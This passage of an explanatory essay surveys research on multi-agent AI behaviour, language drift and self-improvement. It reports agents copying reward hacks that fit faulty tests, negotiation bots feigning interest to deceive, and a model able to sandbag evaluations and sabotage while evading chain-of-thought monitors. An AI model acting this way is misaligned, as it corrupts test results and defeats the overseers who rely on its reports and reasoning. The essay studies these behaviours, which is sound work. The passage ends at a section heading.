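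Li traced six themes from the most famous posts to their first appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with accounts that posted irregularly. The manifestos started with an account in the middle group, and their share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's file of suggestions. Li could not determine where talk of a secret language came from. It persisted better than the other themes after the restart, so agents may have sustained some of it themselves, but a post proposing a private language does not show that agents used one.

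The agents also interacted too little to organise much. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all on one day. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), a much larger analysis of over 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents, found that activity was concentrated in a few accounts and that attention to posts faded over time. Similar patterns occur on human forums, and they can arise without any common plan.

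Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents, which suggests that it cared more about the technology for connecting them than about their posts.

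### How cheating spreads

Moltbook had no control group, so nobody can tell how its agents would have behaved without one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the missing comparison in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not finish. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

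When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams. Each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. When the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members who saw an empty file and no such sentence.

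Vaid favors the explanation that agents take "accepted" as permission. The label does matter, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the next agent also learns a working method from the cheat, and this seems to account for much of the effect. 54 of 84 agents still copied without the labels or the sentence about acceptance. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

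Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the earlier contrast between 94% and 4%, because Vaid planted only one cheater per network and the others began cheating on their own, so neighbours may have cheated partly for shared reasons. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. The timing of warnings also mattered. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so after the same warning about an accepted one.

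The cheating spread through shared files, but mostly while the cheat itself was in view. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

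Something similar has happened outside controlled experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that shared a hidden message board during a cyberattack, where some cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue and used methods that others had posted.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

Groups can also go wrong when nobody sets a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500, and 28 of the 100 test patients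 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases, and the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of patients' cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams fell short of the single agent by only 3 points with Mythos Preview, but by 12 to 17 points with the other models. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

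Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation fits the news task less well. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a designated safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a safety document given to every programmer. The document on its own did not lead agents to test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious.

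In those teams, every agent worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user and made the users share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. One agent serving all the users usually did better than a team. With Claude Opus 5 and the computing budget, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

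In the group orders, agents often acted before loading a message that contained one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it at least 94% of the time, but it was in that agent's context at that point only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and forced the agent to read its messages first, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

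At the clinic, shared patient notes were more useful than messages. Opus 5 teams without messaging correctly booked urgent patients and rebooked the patients they displaced in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for teams with messaging. Adding three instructions, including one to book before ending the call, raised the messaging teams to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The model's weights did not change, so the messaging teams already had the ability but had been using it badly.

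### Habits that spread and abilities that grow

A habit spreads when more agents start doing something that one of them already does, whereas an ability grows when agents start to succeed at tasks they previously couldn't do. Vaid's experiments are strong evidence that habits spread, but agents working alone also cheated occasionally, so the cheat was not a new ability. The evidence that groups of agents make one another more capable is much weaker.

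A group of agents will usually get more done than one agent, so a fair test has to account for how much work they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while searching software for security flaws. They built tools, specialised and found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, about a third as many per token. But the independent agents had to search only the core of each program, and when Anthropic counted only flaws found there, the two methods did about equally well. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that could choose between studying their peers' skills and working alone. The agents built on their peers' skills but did not outperform independent learners that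 used the same number of tokens.

Practicing together does not guarantee improvement either. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), human groups got better over ten rounds of a coordination game, while groups of language models mostly stayed the same and sometimes got worse. Copying the most successful member can even be harmful. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations that imitated whichever strategies scored best. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.

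Stored text can still make an agent more capable. In the simplest case, a strong agent writes instructions for a weak one, as in *Skill Transfer* (2026), though this has the same limit as distillation. *Learning on the Job* (2026) went further by giving an agent a memory of whether its past attempts had succeeded and of the corrections it received afterwards. With Mistral Large, the agent's success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a version with a fixed library of documents. In the experiments, the agent solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The memory remained useful when the researchers gave it to a different model. The agent improved without any training, but it relied on outside verdicts and corrections, which Moltbook's upvotes did not provide.

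## Why trained chatbots drift away from human language

Training gives a chatbot an outside score and changes its weights to raise that score. Anything the score doesn't measure can change too, and when two chatbots train by talking to each other, that can include their English. When nothing rewards trained programs for keeping to ordinary human language, they can move away from it, which is called language drift. The best-known case comes from Facebook's AI research laboratory. In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that the laboratory had shut down two chatbots for inventing a language of their own.

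### Books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, wanted a chatbot that could negotiate with people in plain English. In their game, two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and must agree on how to split them. Each player also has a private list of what the items are worth. The whole pool is worth 10 points on either list, but the lists overlap enough that the players can't both get all 10. If player A ends up with $n_i$ items of kind $i$, each worth $v_i$ to A, the reward is

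$$r^A = \begin{cases}\sum_i v_i\, n_i & \text{if both players record the same deal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both players also get zero if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

The researchers first paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play the game with each other, and collected 5,808 dialogues. They then trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues by predicting the next word, given the player's list and the conversation so far. The resulting model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily when negotiating.

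Next came reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a good one. One copy of the imitation model negotiated with another. After each dialogue, the training algorithm moved the first copy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r^A-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

The sum runs over the words $x_t$ that A wrote in a dialogue of $T$ words, and $g$ stands for the items and A's values. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the word more likely. $\mu$ is the average of past rewards, and $\gamma = 0.95$ gives later words more influence. If A scores 9 when the average is 6, the last word gets a push of +3, and a word 20 places earlier gets about +1.1. If A scores 2, the same words get a push in the opposite direction, and neither calculation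 uses the words' meaning.

Lewis and colleagues also gave the model a way to plan. Before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

| Model | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
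| With reinforcement | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The model with both additions beat the imitation model easily and people narrowly. But against people it averaged only 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7. It got good terms when people agreed to a deal, but they often preferred to take nothing.

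In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the partner model that the agent practices with. About 80% of the human dialogues ended in a deal, so a model that imitates them will agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a split worth nothing to it. An agent that trains against such a partner cannot learn that people walk away. When Chawla and colleagues trained the agent against a tougher partner, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal fell from about 20% to 10%. The people negotiating with the agent averaged 6.2 points instead of 4.7, and the agent's own score did not change significantly.

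Lewis and colleagues also found many dialogues in which the model feigned interest in worthless items. In one, it had two hats worth five points each, and four books and a ball worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to take only the hats, and got all 10 points. The researchers concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive". Nobody programmed this behaviour, but the reward is enough to explain it, because asking for too much and then conceding part of it led to good deals. The dialogues don't show that the network represented what its partner believed.

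### A reward for the deal and not for the English

The reward formula includes only items and their values, so two dialogues that end in the same split get the same score, even if one is in polite English and the other is gibberish. The formula therefore does not penalize changes in wording that leave the deal the same.

Suppose A and B are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 1 point to A, each ball 3 and each hat nothing. To B, the book is worth 4, each hat 3 and each ball nothing. A could write "I'll take the three balls and you can have the rest". If B agrees, A scores 9 and B scores 10. Now suppose A instead writes "balls to me to me to me", with one "to me" for each ball. If B's network happens to treat the repetitions as a count, both players record the same deal and get the same scores. The algorithm then makes every word of the odd message more likely, as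 it would have done for the English one. If B is training too, it becomes a little more likely to read the message the same way next time. After thousands of dialogues, the pair may have a working code that nobody else can follow.

The code can only develop if B changes along with A. If B keeps the weights of the original imitation model, it has learned from people, who don't count by repeating "to me". It will probably record a different split, both players will score zero, and the algorithm will make A's message less likely. Lewis and colleagues froze the partner for this reason, after finding that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". After every four reinforcement updates, they also trained the model with one imitation update on the human dialogues, which makes strange messages less likely whatever they score.

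These remedies limited the drift in the paper. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 5 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if choosing among five equally likely words. On messages written by people, the imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the reinforced model 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this small rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

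The same remedies were much less effective in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019), which repeated the task with a frozen partner and the same four-to-one mix. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different messages the agent used across 200 test games fell from 109 to 5. The agent kept insisting on hats and balls until the simulated partner gave in.

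On a second task, which included questions about train times, Zhao and colleagues got their best score with no imitation updates. The agent's success rate rose from 61% to 79%, but its replies became strings of placeholders for train numbers, places and days that satisfied the scoring script. Perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. To address this, they separated the choice of what to convey from the writing of the sentence, and let reinforcement change only the part of the network that makes the choice. That version also reached 79%, with a perplexity of 5.22.

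### How the story became a shutdown

When Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017, its blog post *Deal or no deal* said that two agents training together had developed "their own language for negotiating", and explained how the researchers had prevented this. On 20 June The Atlantic printed a sample, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces. An agent called Bob writes lines such as "i can i i everything else". The other agent, Alice, keeps replying that "balls have zero to me", with "to me" repeated up to eight times. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

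Fast Co. Design followed with a longer article on 14 July, in which Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, explained that there had been no reward for sticking to English. As an example of how a code might work, he suggested that saying "the" five times could mean five copies of an item.

Batra's example shows how repetition can represent a number, but it does not translate what Alice wrote, because her eight repetitions exceed the seven items in the paper's largest pool. They also take longer to write than "I want all the balls", which counts against the popular idea that the chatbots had found an efficient shorthand. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the chatbots received points for efficiency, but the paper's reward has no such term. Some of the repetition may have carried information between the two networks, and some probably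 remained only because training never penalised it.

The alarm came in late July, after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly about the dangers of AI. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces the story from an Inquisitr article of 29 July to Tech Times and then to the Indian news agency IANS, which wrongly reported that the experiment took place a few days after the argument. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) quotes one headline, "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". An Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (The Register, 2017).

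Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July. Mike Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project was still going. The team had stopped the runs in which the English went wrong because it wanted chatbots that could talk to people, and had then changed the training. Lewis added that if this was "shutting down AI", every AI researcher does it whenever they stop a job on a machine. The Independent later added a note to its article, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), saying that the researchers had not acted out of fear, but it kept the headline. The headlines were partly true, since the researchers did end some experiments, but the June paper had already described the fix at least six weeks before Batra's comment.

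The drift did not much surprise specialists. Ryan Lowe, a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that it was a "very general phenomenon". OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes agents with a large vocabulary that compressed a whole instruction, such as telling the red agent to go to the blue landmark, into a single utterance. OpenAI discouraged this by rewarding agents for using words that were already common.

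### Gibberlink

A 2025 video looks like a more advanced case of the same thing. In it, two AI voice agents discuss a hotel booking for a wedding, discover that they are both AI, and switch from English to chirps like an old modem's. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the demonstration, called Gibberlink, at a London hackathon run by the voice company ElevenLabs.

The chirps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that sends data as sound, and were not invented by the agents. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces Starkov's explanation that the programmers told each agent to switch if it believed the other was an AI that supported the protocol. To switch, an agent used a software tool that ended the voice call and started ggwave, while the language model continued the same conversation. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*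 adds that the agents did not know in advance that they would be talking to another AI, so the recognition was unscripted. The devices displayed parts of the exchange as text, and anyone could decode the sounds with ggwave's public web page.

No training took place during the Gibberlink call, and the chirps encoded ordinary language. The same is true of the Moltbook posts that proposed a private language. Facebook's chatbots still used English words, but no longer with their usual meanings, so their exchange is much harder to decode than Gibberlink's.

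### The written reasoning of language models

Developers now use a similar reward on a much larger scale. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. When it practises on maths problems, the reward can depend on whether the final answer is right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training then shapes the working only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Much like Alice's English, the wording of the chain of thought can change without lowering the reward if the answer is still right, and here no second player has to understand it.

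The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded accuracy and format, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well but had problems with "poor readability, and language mixing". For its next model, R1, DeepSeek supplied examples before reinforcement learning began and added a reward for keeping to one language. Facebook had done something similar eight years earlier.

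OpenAI's o3 produced stranger text. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from its reasoning. The discussion also cites figures for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, whose reasoning was 0.55% non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context but were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

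The people in that discussion disagree about whether reinforcement produces such text by default. One participant finds the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of them are more capable, and suspects that something particular to OpenAI's training made o3 different. Another replies that outsiders don't know what the other companies did to keep the reasoning readable. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude's reasoning text directly until the 4.5 generation, and later models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones, so Claude's clear English is weak evidence about what reinforcement does alone. The second participant also reports that o3's worst repetitions appeared during safety training, and that before then its words had drifted in meaning but did not loop.

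R1-Zero is more useful evidence about drift than o3 or Claude because DeepSeek published how it trained the model. It suggests that rewarding only the outcome does cause drift, but only a moderate amount. Even the participant who doubts that drift is the default accepts that R1-Zero had problems, but remembers its reasoning as much more legible than o3's.

There may also be a limit to how far useful reasoning can move from human language, since language models learn to reason from human text. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, one researcher rewarded a small model for correct answers and unreadable reasoning, but the model didn't learn to reason in a way that was both unreadable and helpful. A larger model might learn to do so.

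Readable reasoning matters because developers use it to check what a model is doing, with an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that the reasoning may reveal what training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The monitor may be a weaker model than the one it checks, so *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) proposes that developers also assess how well weaker models can follow a strong model's reasoning.

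This makes the 2017 remedies harder to apply. A developer who rewards a model for a readable chain of thought may also unintentionally reward it for leaving out whatever a reader would object to. The reasoning would then be fluent but much less informative. DeepSeek's measures seem safer in this respect, because examples given at the start and a reward for using one language don't directly penalise the model for writing down a bad plan.

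Recent evidence from OpenAI shows that a model can reason in good English and still evade monitoring. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI treated its models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, has much better control, scoring 60.9% according to Forkast, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

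OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The decline in monitoring is therefore a different problem from Facebook's. Alice and Bob negotiated in words that people couldn't interpret, whereas Astra can leave the relevant part out. More readable text would not help a monitor find what was left out, and OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

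## Whether programs can make each other more capable by talking

Facebook's negotiating chatbots got better at bargaining because the rules of their game gave every deal a score. Ordinary conversation between two chatbots has no such score. Sceptics often argue that simply training each chatbot on what the other wrote would teach them nothing and slowly make both worse.

### The argument from information

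A chatbot's software computes each reply from the model's weights, the context and some random numbers. The random numbers contain no information about the world, so any such information in a reply was already in the weights or the context.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $M$ the weights and context, and $Y$ the text. The mutual information $I(W;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much a reader of $Y$ can learn about $W$. If the world affects the text only by way of $M$, then

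$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;M)$$

This theorem is called the data processing inequality. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin in a locked room, and a model has read only one report of the result, from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The model can paraphrase the report or discuss it with a copy of itself for a week, but nobody who reads the results can expect to call the toss correctly more than 90% of the time.

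Training is a further step of processing, so if a developer trains a new model $M'$ from scratch on $Y$ alone, then $I(W;M') \le I(W;Y) \le I(W;M)$, and the chain continues for every later generation. The last premise is that real training loses some information each time, because the text is finite and the new model fits it imperfectly. Later models can't recover what earlier ones lost, so the errors accumulate.

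The theorem is not in dispute. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper sceptical of self-improvement, builds on it but accepts that extra computation can improve access to information already in the inputs, and that observation or independent verification can supply new information. These are large concessions, because most of the successes described below depend on extra computation, new information or both.

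Two different models can also teach each other without violating the inequality, since the limit then applies to their combined information. A model trained on medical textbooks can pass on their contents to one that wasn't, but two copies of the same model have no such knowledge to exchange.

### Model collapse

A bell curve shows how the errors build up. Its mean sets the centre and its variance measures the width. Draw 100 samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, discard the old one, and repeat. The simplest way to fit the new curve is to take the samples' mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the new variance is on average too small by a factor of $1 - 1/100$. After $k$ generations, the expected variance is

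$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = 0.99^k\,\sigma_0^2$$

This is about 37% of the original after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the corrected variance still shrinks to zero. The average variance across runs stays at its starting value only because the curve becomes very wide in a few of them. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a curve fitted to a million samples would need something like a million generations to shrink as much.

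In language, rare words and facts disappear first. If a word occurs once in a long training text, a model that reproduces word frequencies perfectly still has a 37% chance of leaving it out of a new text of the same length, and a successor that learns only from that text will never write it. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs $\lambda$ times in the original text survives $k$ rounds of this training with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word that occurs ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurs a hundred times has more than a 99.99% chance.

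*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made "model collapse" widely known as the name for this loss of variety and accuracy over generations. The researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on real text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. When later models were trained without any real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Later models produced more of the text that was most probable under the first model, but also some sequences that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

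Developers do not have to throw away their real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacing the data at each generation with adding the new text to the old, and found that adding avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs. The bell curve helps to explain this. If each generation adds 100 samples to the pile and fits a curve to the whole pile, generation $k$ works with $100k$ samples, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of only $1-1/(100k^2)$. Even an infinite number of generations then leaves most of the width intact:

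$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{100k^2}\right)\approx 0.984$$

According to a summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data the developer keeps, and how the training set grows. Accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions, and a biased choice of samples can speed up collapse. Researchers also define collapse in different ways. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition without getting worse from one generation to the next.

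Model collapse is therefore a real danger in a closed loop, but it is fairly easy to avoid. Avoiding it only keeps the next model about as good as the last, so the sceptic can still ask where any improvement would come from.

### What computation can add

The rules of chess fit on a page, and in a strict sense they determine the best move in every position. If the inequality is the right measure, a program that learns to play brilliantly from the rules alone has therefore gained no information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as a sign that it is the wrong measure, using the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength without any human games. The classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who knows every theorem as soon as the axioms are given, whereas an observer with limited computing power can learn something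 new from a proof.

Finzi and colleagues propose a different quantity, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. To measure it, they trained language models to predict rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. Under rule 15 the rows follow a simple repeating pattern, which the model learned at once, leaving little else to learn. Rule 30 produces rows that were effectively random to the model, so it learned almost nothing. With rule 54 the model kept improving for a long time as it learned more structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same effort to run, so only some computations create material worth learning from. A conversation in which two chatbots keep exchanging compliments is presumably closer to rule 15, because it is repetitive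 and offers little to learn.

A language model can also contain knowledge that it rarely uses, and may give the right answer in some of its attempts but not in the one it rates most likely. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes training that brings out this "hidden knowledge". The model generates many answers, chooses among them by its own scoring, and learns to give the chosen kind of answer straight away. The paper treats this as a gain in computation rather than in information. The improved model does on its first attempt what previously took fifty. The method cannot work if the model's scoring does not favour its better answers.

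### What a checker can add

A checker is any outside test that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Checkers are useful because judging an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, while checking that 89 × 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. This difference in effort grows quickly for larger numbers, and modern cryptography depends on it. Running a program against its tests takes less skill than writing it, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof that it could never have found.

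With a checker, a program that is usually wrong can produce answers that are nearly always right. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the probability that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, and the checker can identify it. Training on the successful attempts then makes similar answers more likely. Without a checker, the developer can't tell which of the 60 answers are right, and about 57 of them are wrong.

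The checker's verdict can teach the model something because the model could not predict it. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, each verdict carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is a full bit when $p$ is one half, 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and nothing at all when the attempts always fail or always succeed.

What a model can learn depends on what checks its work. Running a program reveals something that an observer with unlimited computing power would already have known. A laboratory experiment or a customer's complaint adds facts about the world that no amount of computation on the model's weights could supply. So a model can get much better at programming with only a computer to check its work, but it can't learn the melting point of a new compound that way.

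For many tasks, judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. A judge needs much of the knowledge that went into writing a research idea to decide whether it is promising, and the same is true even of deciding whether a maths question makes sense.

### Self-play with a checker: Absolute Zero

*LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. The rules determined who had won each game, and its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Language models need substitutes for both, because ordinary questions have no built-in rules for judging answers and no evenly matched opponent.

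In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have one model both propose and solve puzzles, and they use the programming language Python to check its work. In each round, the model is shown a few of its earlier puzzles and told to write something different, and it first writes a short program and an input for it. At the start, the only example is a program that returns its input unchanged.

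Python then runs the new program to find the output. The training software discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice. Suppose the program adds the smallest and largest numbers in a list, and the input is 4, 1, 7. The output is 8, and the software can make three kinds of puzzle from this by hiding the output, the input or the program. In the first, the solver has to predict the 8 from the program and the list. In the second, it has to find any list for which the program gives 8. In the third, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it has not seen.

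Python marks the solver's answers, and the proposer receives a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a puzzle, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, 0.125 for one it gets right in seven of eight, and nothing for an impossible puzzle. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights for both roles before the next round. The proposer does best by staying just ahead of the solver, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent did.

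Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and maths problems, which they had not used in training:

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |

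The middle-sized Qwen model beat the best similar model trained on thousands of problems collected by people, which scored 48.6. "Zero data" refers only to the absence of such problems, since the Qwen models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code before self-play began. The model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it practised only on Python puzzles, which suggests that much of the gain came from maths it already partly knew. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a supporting 2025 finding that reinforcement learning with a checker mostly made models more reliable at reasoning they could already produce occasionally.

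Self-play can produce new knowledge as well as bring out old knowledge, since AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. But it had a perfectly reliable way to score each game, and it played a very large number of them. Language models start with far more knowledge, so it is harder to tell how much of what they gain is new.

The gains also depend on the model being able to solve some of the problems. On puzzles like those in its training, the 3-billion-weight model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) attributes such plateaus partly to problems the model never solves, which give it no reward to learn from. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts will all fail 99% of the time. The paper's remedy, showing the model a reference solution and having it write its own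 version, requires outside help.

SPIRAL, another method from this line of work, has language models play competitive games against themselves, so the results can be checked using the rules of the game. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that the method improved the models' reasoning without human labels, but warns that self-play can lead to brittle competence.

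### Self-play without a checker: R-Zero

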